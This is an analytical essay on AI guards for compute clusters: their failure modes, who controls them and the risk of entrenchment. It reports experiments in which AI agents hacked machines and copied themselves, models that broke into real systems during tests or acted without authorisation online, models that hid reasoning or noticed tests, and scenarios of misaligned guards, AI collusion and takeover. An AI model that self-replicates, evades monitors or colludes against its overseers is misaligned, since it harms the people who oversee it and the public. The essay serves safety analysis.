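Palisade Research tested whether AI agents could copy themselves onto other computers without human help in a May 2026 experiment that Futurism reported. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, an agent had to break into another computer, obtain its login details, and start a working model there with the same instructions and tools.

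According to The Decoder, the researchers used two set-ups. In one, open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, copied themselves. In the other, models such as Claude and GPT installed a copy of Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, because they have no access to their own weights.

| Model | What it copied | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own weights | 6–19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own weights | 33% |
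| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's weights | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's weights | 81% |

Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, had managed only about 5%. Qwen3.6-27B ran on a single A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, so an agent of this kind needs very little hardware.

A successful copy could attack another machine. Whether this chain grows or dies out depends on the success rate and on how many suitable machines each copy can find. At a 33% success rate, a copy needs to attack just over three machines on average to produce one new copy, and at 6% it needs to attack about 17. Palisade also built a simulator that extrapolates from its results to the real world, but the experiment didn't measure how many suitable machines an agent could find there.

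The conditions were much easier than those an escaped AI would face. Live Science reported that the researchers had deliberately made the target machines vulnerable. The agents were also acting on instructions, so the experiment tested whether they could copy themselves, not whether they would do so unprompted. Outside experts told Live Science they worried more about criminals using AI agents to automate familiar attacks.

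Breaking in and starting a copy is also only part of surviving in the wild. RepliBench, an earlier set of 86 tasks by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, covers four abilities: obtaining resources, getting the weights out of the developer's systems, copying them to new machines, and staying there for a long time. They tested five leading models and concluded that none was yet a credible threat, although the models succeeded at many of the separate parts and were improving rapidly. Palisade's experiment mostly concerns copying the weights to new machines. For Claude and GPT, it skipped getting the weights out, which may be the hardest part for a model whose developer guards its weights carefully.

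Real systems can be vulnerable too. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told its models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environments online, so the models didn't need a previously unknown flaw to get out. They treated real systems as part of the exercise and broke into some of them. Anthropic was testing them without the extra safeguards it puts on its public models. The incident suggests that Palisade's high success rates don't come entirely from its planted flaws, although a model that breaks into a system still has to complete other steps to copy itself there.

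Anthropic warned in October 2026 that AI models may be able to replicate themselves without access to a data centre. If so, occupying new racks would still leave rogue models many other machines to run on.

The most capable models need more hardware. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs about 1,000 GB of memory, which takes four of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips. It would have to run on a server or a group of well-connected smaller machines, so a guard that covered most servers would at least leave fewer places to run it. This benefit shrinks as smaller models become more capable.

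### Attackers choose the target

Defenders of a computer network have several advantages over an escaped AI. They can read their own source code, fix a flaw on every machine at once, and use the best models before attackers can. Open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in hacking ability, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A company that spends those months searching its own systems for flaws can fix many before anyone with a downloaded model finds them.

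There is also no sign yet of a general collapse in security. Epoch AI polled American adults in June and September 2026 and detected no increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. But three months is a short time, and people polled about their own devices would probably not know whether someone had broken into a data centre.

Defenders can lose their head start if they are slow to install a fix. When a developer publishes a security fix, an attacker can study it to find the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't installed the fix yet. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 did this without human help. In a controlled environment, it built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The researchers could not repeat the result with Chrome. Owners of AI clusters face the same problem, and may take longer to install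 fixes because firmware updates can require restarting a whole rack.

An attacker's ability to choose its target matters most when it needs only a little hardware. Suppose a million organisations have a machine that could run an escaped AI, and the AI can break into 1% of them. Improving security tenfold reduces the number it can break into from 10,000 to 1,000, but it still needs only one. If the AI instead needs a cluster large enough for a major training run, and only 200 sites have one, the same improvement reduces the expected number of vulnerable sites from two to 0.2.

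Large clusters are therefore a much better place for a guard than computers in general. There are few of them, their owners can afford professional security, and an intruder has to use them for weeks. A trusted AI on the cluster would help if it could spot misuse that the owner's other security missed, but defenders already have better odds there than elsewhere.

### The coverage each threat requires

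Occupation would help most against an AI agent that starts its own training run inside a company willing to use it. The company only has to cover the machines that the agent can reach, so worldwide coverage hardly matters. New hardware can also quickly become most of a fast-growing company's fleet. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI. If its stock of chips grew at the same rate, those added after today would make up 75% of the total in one year and 94% in two. A company could also install a guard on its older machines through its provisioning server, so it wouldn't have to leave any large cluster open to the agent.

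Occupation could make it harder for an escaped AI to grow rapidly, but probably couldn't stop it from surviving. The AI could run on an older server, a smuggled one or perhaps a gaming computer. But if most large clusters had a guard, it would have trouble training a stronger successor or running millions of copies. The numbers support only this limited form of the free-energy argument, which depends on the owners of those clusters guarding their old chips as well as their new ones.

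A company or state that trains in secret on its own chips is largely out of an occupier's reach. Even if a manufacturer put a guard on every new chip, the guard wouldn't cover the 53 million chips already sold or those China makes for itself. Better training methods would make these unguarded chips more useful every year. Guarding new hardware might keep a secret developer from catching up with the leading ones, but it couldn't keep that developer below a fixed level of danger for long.

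## What happens when the guard itself fails

A guard that can refuse every job on a cluster can also bring the cluster to a halt. An update could break the guard, or an intruder could take control of it. The guard could also block legitimate work while running as designed. Or it could be misaligned, in which case the owner has given a rogue AI the hardware the guard was meant to protect. Some measures against one of these failures make another more likely.

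### The CrowdStrike update

The security company CrowdStrike sells a program called Falcon that watches for intruders on its customers' computers. On Windows, part of Falcon runs inside the operating system's kernel. This makes Falcon hard for an intruder to switch off, but it also means an error in Falcon can crash the whole computer.

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent Falcon a small file describing new attacks to look for. According to the company's root-cause analysis, the file required Falcon to examine 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the twenty-first, it read memory outside the permitted area, and Windows crashed.

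CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed by then, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many crashed again on every restart, before they could fetch a corrected file, so staff had to start each one in a repair mode and delete the faulty file by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. Parametrix, which models insurance losses, put the direct cost to America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

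Like Falcon, a guard on AI clusters would probably have deep privileges, run as identical copies on many machines and receive frequent updates. The incident is good evidence that one mistake in such software can stop millions of machines within minutes, without an attacker. But it is a poor guide to how often this happens, since security companies send out updates all the time and very few cause anything similar.

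The crashed computers were also useless to everyone, including any intruder. An update to a guard against rogue training would be more dangerous if it left the machines running but made the guard approve every job. That failure wouldn't disrupt anyone's work, so it might go unnoticed for months. Engineers were also able to trace Falcon's crash to one missing value, but a new version of an AI guard might judge some jobs differently for reasons that nobody could find in its weights.

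The usual remedy is to release updates in stages. CrowdStrike already let customers delay new versions of the program itself, but it sent files of this type to everyone at once. If it had sent the file to 1% of the machines and stopped at the first crashes, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike has since released these files in stages.

But staging takes time. If an update that fixes a security hole goes out in five daily stages, attackers have four days to study the fix and attack the machines updated last. Staging also reveals only the faults that appear quickly on a few machines. A misaligned guard that behaved well until it controlled most of the cluster would pass every stage.

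### The hijacked AI tools at Binance

In October 2026, thieves took about $6.34 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, after using the company's own AI tools to move through its network. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) gives Binance's account of how they did it.

In June, a Binance engineer looking for an AI coding product downloaded an altered installer. Binance later noticed unusual activity and replaced the device, but the attackers had already learned about the engineer and some colleagues. In September, someone posing as a project director interviewed a Binance engineer twice for a job, then asked the engineer to complete a coding assignment. The engineer opened it on a work computer, where it ran malicious code that the security software didn't detect.

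On 20 October the attackers used a compromised computer and Binance's internal AI tools to reach the devices of two engineers who worked on the company's wallets. On one device they found a digital pass that let its holder install software on Binance's systems. They eventually reached the service that signs transfers, and on 29 October they moved the money, bypassing the normal withdrawal process. Five wallets sent out 233 million units of the currency XRP in four minutes.

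Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, reports that about $3 billion had been frozen by 2 November. The attackers' software destroyed itself and its traces as it ran, which made the theft harder to investigate. Binance has since rebuilt its internal AI tools.

The theft shows the danger of giving any AI system broad access to a company's machines, because whoever controls the AI gets the same access. A guard that ran on every machine in a cluster would be even more useful to hijack. The attackers also had nine days between reaching the wallet engineers' devices and taking the money, even though the company had good reason to watch closely.

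But Binance's tools were not guards, and people were directing them, so the theft isn't evidence of what a misaligned AI would do. Much of the groundwork, such as the altered installer and the fake job interviews, didn't involve Binance's AI tools.

Narrow powers would make a hijacked guard less useful to a thief. Suppose the guard can read each job and tell the scheduler whether to run it, but can't log in to other machines, install software or change its own rules. A thief who controlled it could still block legitimate jobs and approve a rogue training run, but couldn't use it to reach an engineer's laptop, as the attackers did at Binance. Separate credentials for each cluster would also stop the thief from moving to another cluster.

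The thief may only want to get one job approved, though, so an owner could require a person to approve any job above a certain size, such as 1,000 chips. Few jobs are that large, so this would take little staff time. Narrow powers also make the guard worse at investigating, since it can't follow a suspicious job onto another machine.

### Blocking the wrong jobs

Even a guard that nobody has broken or hijacked will make mistakes, and misuse detectors at AI companies give some idea of how many. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Anthropic's Claude models judge their own conversations. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction for the model to state whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, and how urgently a person should look at it.

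On the model Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations. The 78% measures agreement with another AI, so the share of real misuse that the method catches could be higher or lower. The method also found some large-scale misuse that others had missed.

Suppose a guard with the same error rates screened 10,000 jobs a day, one of which was an attempt at rogue training. It would have a 78% chance of stopping the rogue job, and would wrongly stop about 100 others. If a person took half an hour to review each stopped job, the reviews would require about six full-time staff, which the owner of a large cluster could easily afford. Keeping the reviewers attentive would be harder, because more than 99% of the alarms would be false, and someone who approved every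 flagged job without looking would almost always be right.

Most of these mistakes would waste little computing time, since the scheduler can run another job while the first waits for review. The guard could also stop only the jobs that would do serious harm if it were right about them, and report the rest to a person while they run.

Asking a model to judge its own work takes little extra compute, because the conversation is already in its memory. This is a reasonable way to catch users who want help with something harmful, but a weak defence against a misaligned model, which would be judging its own misbehaviour.

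### If the guard is misaligned

A misaligned guard is already running on every machine and deciding which jobs may start, and the staff are used to seeing it use computing power. It could approve its own training run and record it as routine maintenance, without needing to break in.

An owner would have to set this risk against the protection that the guard provides. Suppose, with invented figures, that a cluster has a 2% chance each year of falling to a rogue AI. A simple program that admits only approved software cuts this to 0.8%, and an AI guard cuts it to 0.5% if it really is aligned. Let *m* be the chance that the guard is misaligned and seizes the cluster itself. The total risk with the AI guard is then

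*m* + (1 − *m*) × 0.5%

This is below 2% as long as *m* is less than about 1.5%, so the AI guard beats having no guard even if its owner isn't very sure of it. It beats the simple program only if *m* is below about 0.3%. The better the simple program is, the more certain the owner has to be about the AI.

Nobody can currently measure *m* that precisely. A thousand tests without a failure would normally support a failure rate below 0.3%, with 95% confidence, but this assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as at other times. A model that recognised the tests and behaved well during them would pass however many were run.

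Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes a case for trusting the company's models. It concludes that unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is "very unlikely", based on four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training processes, the particular training that the current models received, and the results of alignment tests. The report rates such misalignment as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each line alone. Combining them justifies more confidence only if they don't all share the same mistake.

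Anthropic also acknowledges that its models may notice tests more often than it believes. Some misalignment may appear only in particular situations, and may be more harmful and harder to find than the company expects. A guard is in an unusual situation of this kind, because it controls a large amount of valuable hardware, often with nobody watching.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses break-ins by its models during cybersecurity tests. It also discusses a separate incident at Britain's AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. In both cases the models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, in which a model argues its way to the conclusion that suits it, and willingness to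 do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Both alignment problems would be serious flaws in a guard. A guard told to keep intruders out, for example, might break into a neighbouring company's server because it suspected an attack from there.

Operators could monitor the guard by reading what it writes as it reasons, but this is becoming less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey argues for monitors that read a model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally.

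In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a pair of models to put these numbers into words. The first model turns a set of activations into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close, so the description has to carry information about the activations. Training doesn't directly reward accurate or even readable descriptions, but the researchers found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it.

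Simpler monitors look for one pattern at a time. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes detectors that use a model's activations to identify when it is cheating to get a high score. The company says they work in real time and at large scale. Such detectors would be useful for monitoring a guard, but they could miss a guard that acted against its owner without cheating on a score.

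Anthropic now runs some monitors that use tools for translating activations into text, but Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. For now, "trusted" can mean that skilled people looked for misalignment with imperfect tools and found nothing disqualifying. That may be enough for a guard that can only refuse jobs, but it is weak evidence for trusting one that controls every machine from the moment it is first switched on. An owner who wanted to check the guard independently would also need access to its weights, which the developers of the best models rarely give.

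A cluster's owner may install a guard even when the risk of it going rogue outweighs its benefit to society. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a similar "dangerous valley" in which an AI system is safe enough for its developer to want to deploy it but not safe enough for deployment to benefit society. Suppose a guard saves the owner $10 million a year in security costs and has a 0.1% yearly chance of going rogue, which would cost the owner $1 billion and everyone else $100 billion. The owner's expected loss is $1 million a year, well below the savings, but everyone else's is $100 million a year.

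Guest and colleagues also warn that work on alignment can create a false sense of security. An owner who installs a trusted AI might drop the approved list or the power meter, and then have no other safeguard if the AI turns out to be untrustworthy. They recommend outside audits, licensing, and keeping deployments reversible.

### One guard or a hundred

The CrowdStrike crash was so widespread because all the affected machines were running the same software. Different sites could use different guards, but whether this helps depends on what the owner, or the public, most wants to avoid.

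Suppose 100 sites each have a guard with a 1% chance per year of failing and losing its site to an intruder. If the guards fail independently, the chance of losing at least one site in a year is about 63% (1 − 0.99^100), and the chance of losing all of them is 1 in 10^200, which is effectively zero. If all 100 sites instead share one guard with the same failure rate, the chance of losing at least one site drops to 1%, but the chance of losing all of them rises to 1%, because a single failure loses every site.

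Both designs lose one site a year on average. Independent guards lose one site in a typical year, while a shared guard usually loses none for decades and then loses every site at once.

A shared guard, with the same model at every site, is therefore better if a single breach would be disastrous. For example, a rogue AI might need only one cluster to train a model that could design a pathogen. Independent guards are better if the disaster would be losing every site, because a rogue AI that held one site in a hundred would still face the computing power of the other 99. The second case matters most for a misaligned guard, since one misaligned model at every site would control all the hardware from the start.

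Designs between these extremes are more realistic. Five different guards could each cover 20 sites. Or 100 separate guards could share components such as a programming library or a base model, with a tenth of each guard's yearly risk of failure coming from a flaw that would make them all fail.

| Design | At least 1 site falls | At least 30 sites fall | All 100 sites fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared guard | 1% | 1% | 1% |
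| Five guards, 20 sites each | 4.9% | 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 100 independent guards | 63% | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 100 guards with some shared flaws | 60% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The shared flaws hardly change the chance of a single breach, but they raise the chance of total loss from practically zero to 1 in 1,000. An owner with 100 guards from 100 suppliers might believe total loss was impossible, unaware that all the suppliers had built on the same model. Engineers can list the libraries that two programs share, but finding out whether two AI models share blind spots is much harder. Models that learned from similar text may well share some.

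Five guards look like a good compromise in this table, if their developers work separately. They would also cost far less to test and maintain than 100.

### Why several guards may check less

Another way to use different guards is to put two at every site and let a job start only if both approve it. If each has a 1% chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail at a given site is 0.01%. Across 100 sites with separate pairs, the chance of at least one breach falls to about 1%, from 63% with one guard per site. Two guards would also block nearly twice as many honest jobs as one would.

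Shared flaws are again the weakness. If a tenth of each guard's failures come from a flaw its partner also has, the chance of at least one breach rises to about 10%.

AI systems may also check less carefully when they work together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of copies of the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. In the teams, a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents.

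The teams' programs were usually less safe than the single agents'. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models ranged from 12 to 17. An owner could not have predicted how a team would behave from how a model behaved on its own, or from how a team did on a different task.

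The researchers then had another model read the transcripts. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to discover that it would harm patients, and to fix the problem when they found it. Some ignored it, and others treated it as someone else's responsibility. On the sepsis task, these differences accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. The explanation was less clear on the news task.

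Several natural remedies did not reliably work, including having agents review one another's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems, and telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety. The best results came from naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and having the manager write a safety document for the whole team.

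These agents were writing software rather than guarding hardware, and all of them were Claude models. Two guards that each judge a whole job have less reason to leave a problem to each other than eight programmers that each write one part. But guards would behave more like the programmers if one read the code, another watched the network and a third checked the user's identity. Each might do its own part well while none judged whether the whole job was dangerous.

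Appointing one of the guards as safety lead could solve that problem, but it would recreate the single point of failure that the owner wanted to avoid. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) found that in a different setting, where several users' agents had to share a budget, a designated leader and clearly stated priorities improved the results. An owner might do better to show each guard the whole job without telling it that another guard will check. Nobody has established whether this would keep AI guards careful.

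A second guard helps unless the guards become very careless. If their failures are independent, two guards are better than one that fails 1% of the time, unless each of the two fails more than 10% of the time. The gaps on the sepsis task were large enough to make failure rates that high conceivable, so an owner should test the guards together before relying on them.

### Failing open or failing closed

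Even the best guards will sometimes stop responding, so the owner has to decide beforehand what the machines do when that happens. They can fail open and let everything through, as an emergency exit unlocks in a power cut, or fail closed and let nothing through.

Failing open is dangerous because an intruder may be able to cause the failure. A guard that goes down at random for an hour a month is absent for only 0.14% of the year, but an intruder who can crash the guard can choose when it is down and doesn't need to fool it.

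Failing closed can be expensive. At $3 per chip-hour, stopping a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $300,000 an hour. A one-hour outage each month would cost $3.6 million a year. An intruder who only wants to cause damage could also do so easily by making the guard fail. And if 100 sites share a guard that fails closed, a faulty update could stop all of them, much as the CrowdStrike file crashed Windows computers at many companies.

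The owner can set different rules for different machines. New racks should fail closed, since they aren't earning anything yet and a few hours' delay costs little. On a working cluster, jobs that the guard has already approved could continue while new ones wait. If the outage lasts, a short program with a list of approved software could take over from the AI and admit only routine jobs, which would avoid most of the lost income. It wouldn't stop a rogue job that had already started, so a power meter or some other simple monitor would have to stay on.

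None of these rules protects against a misaligned guard, because it would keep responding normally. Failing closed could even make such a guard harder to remove, since switching it off would stop the owner's business. Having a simple program ready to take over also reduces the pressure to keep the guard running.

The owner also needs a way to repair a guard that has failed closed. If the guard must approve all software before it runs, a guard in this state will also block the update that would fix it. CrowdStrike's customers could still repair their computers because Windows can start without most added software. A guarded cluster would need an equivalent, such as a switch inside the building that two people have to turn together.

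## Who would control the guard, and whether control could be taken back

A guard that works perfectly will enforce any rules chosen by the person or organisation that holds the keys to change them. On a single cluster this matters little, because the owner already decides who may use the machines. But if the same guard were on every new AI chip in the world, whoever held the keys would decide which companies, researchers and countries could use new hardware, even if no rogue AI ever appeared.

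### From stopping rogue training to choosing who computes

Whoever controlled the guard could damage a competitor simply by delaying its approvals. Leading training runs are growing fivefold a year, so a company whose run waits three months for approval falls behind by a factor of about 1.5. If the guard also examined each job's code, its controller could learn what every rival was training and how.

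Researchers might need the holder's permission to test the guard for flaws. The holder could refuse on the ground that published flaws help attackers, and because this is sometimes true, outsiders would find it hard to tell caution from censorship. If a country relied on imported chips for its hospitals, tax office and air defences, the holder could get concessions from it just by threatening to withhold approval.

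At first, anyone the guard refused could turn to the roughly 53 million H100-equivalents already in use. That supply would shrink as old chips wore out, even if the world's total stock stopped growing. If a fifth of the remaining old chips failed each year and guarded ones replaced them, the holder would control 20% of the total after one year, 49% after three and 67% after five. If the stock also kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the holder would control 97% after three years.

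About 27 million old chips would still be working at that point, too few to compete with the leaders but enough to train a dangerous model in secret. The holder would therefore gain most of the commercial and political power long before the guard provided most of its safety benefit.

### A company, a government or an international body

A chip manufacturer could gain control of the guard fastest, because it already writes the firmware. Courts, regulators and shareholders can restrain a company, but a few people inside it may make the final decisions. *Nvidia Tightens Security Ahead of Jensen Huang's Hearings* (Yildirim, 2026) describes a reorganisation that NVIDIA announced on 30 November. A new national security team will assess the risks of the company's products, services and customers. Its head and the chief security officer will report to the chief executive, while a new chief compliance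 officer will report to the chief executive and the board. If these three officers shared the keys to a guard, only the compliance officer would have a formal way to bypass the chief executive.

A national government has more legitimacy, and in a democracy voters can replace it, but foreigners who depend on the chips can't. In 2026 the Trump administration cut off access to Fable, Anthropic's AI model, and Manthorpe, in *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, writes that the decision caused "a major panic" among people outside the United States who think about AI. A government that could also refuse jobs on chips it had already exported would have much more influence over other countries. It would also have an army and a police force, so the guard would add to power that was already hard to resist.

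An international body would spread control among states. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book on AI risk, proposes letting only member countries own or operate certain AI chips, under international supervision. No single member could easily turn such a body against the rest. But it would have no territory or army, so the country that housed the machines holding its keys could seize them. Members might also deadlock, as the permanent members of the UN Security Council often do, and no electorate could vote the body out.

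If the guard runs only on one company's racks, that company is the obvious choice to control it. If it runs on every new chip, an international body with narrow powers is probably the least dangerous of the three options, but it would take the longest to set up and be the hardest to dissolve.

### The H20 dispute

China has already objected to the possibility that Americans could control its imported chips. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA and demanded an explanation of "backdoor safety risks" in its H20 chip, along with supporting material, Fortune (2025) reported. NVIDIA had designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. The United States had reversed a ban on exporting the chip weeks earlier, according to Reuters' *Nvidia denies backdoor risks in H20 AI chip amid China's cybersecurity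 concerns* (2025).

Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* translates the Chinese regulator's statement. The regulator noted that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and that American AI experts had said NVIDIA's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Neither point shows that the H20 contained a back door, and NVIDIA said its chips had none.

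On 5 August David Reber, NVIDIA's chief security officer, published a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (Windows Central). He wrote that NVIDIA's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (quoted in Sun, 2025). Reber argued that a built-in switch would be a permanent weakness outside the owner's control, which hackers and hostile states would try to exploit. His example was the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993 with built-in access for itself. Researchers found flaws in it, and the project failed. He distinguished a kill switch from services like remote wiping on a phone, which the user chooses to turn on.

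NVIDIA's argument is strong against a secret switch or one with a single key. It is weaker against a licensing system that buyers know about and several parties control, although such a system would still give attackers a central target. NVIDIA also had a commercial reason to make the argument, because any suspicion that its chips could be controlled remotely could cost it sales in China.

In December 2025 NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, its optional monitoring service. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) reports that the company confirmed the service could show which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. NVIDIA privately told Congressman Foster that chip tracking was feasible. This doesn't contradict Reber's post, because a chip can report its location without letting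 anyone turn it off.

The Chip Security Act could make such reports compulsory. China's regulator reacted strongly to a proposal just for tracking, so the Chinese government is very unlikely to accept an AI that stays on the hardware and takes American orders.

### How a temporary guard could become permanent

Entrenchment is a hold on power that others can no longer practically remove. Rulers usually lose power because they die, because the people who carry out their orders stop obeying, or because a rival defeats them. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could prevent all of these and keep an institution pursuing the same goals for an extremely long time. They call this lock-in. Their argument has four main steps:

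1. Digital storage can preserve a detailed statement of someone's goals without losing any information.
2. AI systems that hold those goals could run an institution without disloyal staff, and could return any system that drifted to a saved copy.
3. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, no outsider could overthrow it.
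4. The institution could then pursue those goals for at least millions of years.

The first step is the least controversial. If each stored bit had a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping in a year, keeping three copies and correcting them once a year by majority vote would reduce the chance of an error to about 3 in a million. Five copies would reduce it to about 1 in 100 million.

The second step requires AI that is reliably aligned with the institution's founders, and nobody can currently verify that an AI is. This makes deliberate lock-in harder, but an attempt could lock in the AI's goals instead of the founders'.

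Control of compute matters most for the third step, because an institution that could stop outsiders from training or running powerful AI on new chips would remove the most likely source of a serious rival.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group might use AI to seize power. A coup has always needed soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse to take part. The paper identifies three ways AI could remove this obstacle. AI systems that replaced those people might be loyal to an institution's leaders. Someone might build a secret loyalty into a model that everyone else trusted. Or a few people might have exclusive access to AI abilities useful in a coup, such as military planning and hacking.

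A universal guard could contribute to all three. It would follow its holder's rules without the objections that human staff might raise. If an engineer had given it a secret loyalty before it was officially approved, attestation would confirm that every chip was running the approved, compromised version. The holder could also train the most powerful models while refusing to let anyone else do so. Davidson and colleagues recommend audits for secret loyalties and sharing powerful AI among several parties, but a single holder could block both.

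But a chip guard alone doesn't give anyone this much power. It can't arrest people or command troops, and governments still rely on human staff for most of their work. If a holder abused its power today, a court could order the manufacturer to change the firmware, and people would enforce the order. Taking back control this way would be much harder if AI systems on the guarded chips did most of the work of the police, the army and the courts. A worldwide guard that people could remove in 2027 might therefore be impossible to remove ten years later, even if the guard itself hadn't changed.

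### The danger of leaving chips unguarded

Refusing to set up a guard could also lead to entrenchment if a worse actor used unguarded chips to seize power. The LessWrong post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes how this could happen, assuming that developers learn to build AGI that follows orders and that nobody stops such systems from spreading. More and more people would then each control an AI that could hide, improve itself and build weapons.

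The post predicts that whoever attacks first will win. It compares the situation to a one-round prisoner's dilemma with many players, in which everyone would do better if all held back, but anyone who holds back may lose to someone who doesn't. In the comments, its author adds that ethical people would hesitate to risk mass destruction, so the worst actor would tend to strike first and control the future.

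One commenter saw a contradiction in the post, which also argues that a pivotal act would be very difficult. The commenter argued that if the first attacker can win and prevent any rival from arising, the attack is a pivotal act, so such acts can't be that hard. If the attacker can't prevent new rivals, the victory won't last. The author replied that a pivotal act could succeed and still be difficult and bloody, and that the worst person might carry it out.

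The danger of an attack grows with the number of AGI owners. The post notes that the nuclear standoff has held so far among nine countries. If each of nine AGI owners had a 1% chance of attacking in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year would be about 8.6%. With 100 owners, it would be 63%.

Suppose every attack succeeds, and let *R* be the yearly chance that someone seizes permanent power without a guard. Let *c* be the share of that risk that the guard removes, and *h* the yearly chance that the guard's holder seizes permanent power instead. When these chances are small, the guard reduces the total risk if

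*h* < *c* × *R*

With nine owners and a guard that removed half the risk, *h* would have to be below 4.3%. These figures are invented, but they show that a guard can be worth having even if its holder isn't completely trustworthy.

An attacker who had to outgrow everyone else would need a lot of compute, so a guard on most large clusters might remove a good share of this risk. But the ruthless people described in the post would also try hardest to become the holder, or to bribe or threaten whoever was. That raises *h*, possibly by a lot. The argument therefore supports restricting access to very large amounts of compute, but gives little support for letting one person or organisation decide who gets it.

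### Consensus-1

*AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, includes an arrangement much like a worldwide guard. The United States and China agree to replace their AI systems with Consensus-1, which the two countries' AIs designed together. The arrangement appears in both of the forecast's endings.

In the slowdown ending, the American AI, Safer-4, is loyal to the small committee that oversees it. The Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, is misaligned and secretly offers to betray China in return for a share of the resources in space. The two AIs prepare a peace treaty that both governments like but that also enforces the AIs' private bargain. Consensus-1's overriding purpose is to uphold this treaty, and later orders or attempts to retrain it can't change that. Factories switch to tamper-evident chips that can run only treaty-compliant AIs, and the two countries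 replace their old chips in stages over several months.

The AIs don't need to find every old chip. Once most of the chips in both countries run Consensus-1, a government that broke the treaty would have to fight its own machines as well as the other country's. Suppose each country has 100 equally useful units of computing power and has replaced 30 of them. A government that broke the treaty would have 70 units against 130, made up of its own 30 replaced units and the other country's 100. After 60 replacements, it would have 40 against 160. The treaty-bound machines would also search for hidden data centres. Consensus-1 could therefore tolerate far more unguarded chips than a guard that only controlled the jobs on its own machines, because it could also act against the chips it didn't control.

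In the slowdown ending, China's AI systems help bring down its government around 2030, and the United States dominates a new world government. In the race ending, the American AI is misaligned too. International monitors watch the United States replace its old AI with Consensus-1, but the new system serves the two AIs that designed it. Humanity has no other AI to turn to, and in 2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone.

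The arrangement fails because each government assumes that the AI negotiating and designing on its behalf is loyal to it. This assumption is false for China in the slowdown ending and for both countries in the race ending. Inspections can't reveal the mistake because they only confirm that the agreed system is running on the agreed chips. By the time the humans find out, nobody can change Consensus-1's purpose.

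The story isn't evidence that any of this will happen, and its authors say the slowdown ending is not a recommendation. Their group, the AI Futures Project, proposed a very different plan in 2026. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reports that the group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, make AI companies more transparent, and spread power across more companies and countries.

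### The British call for human control

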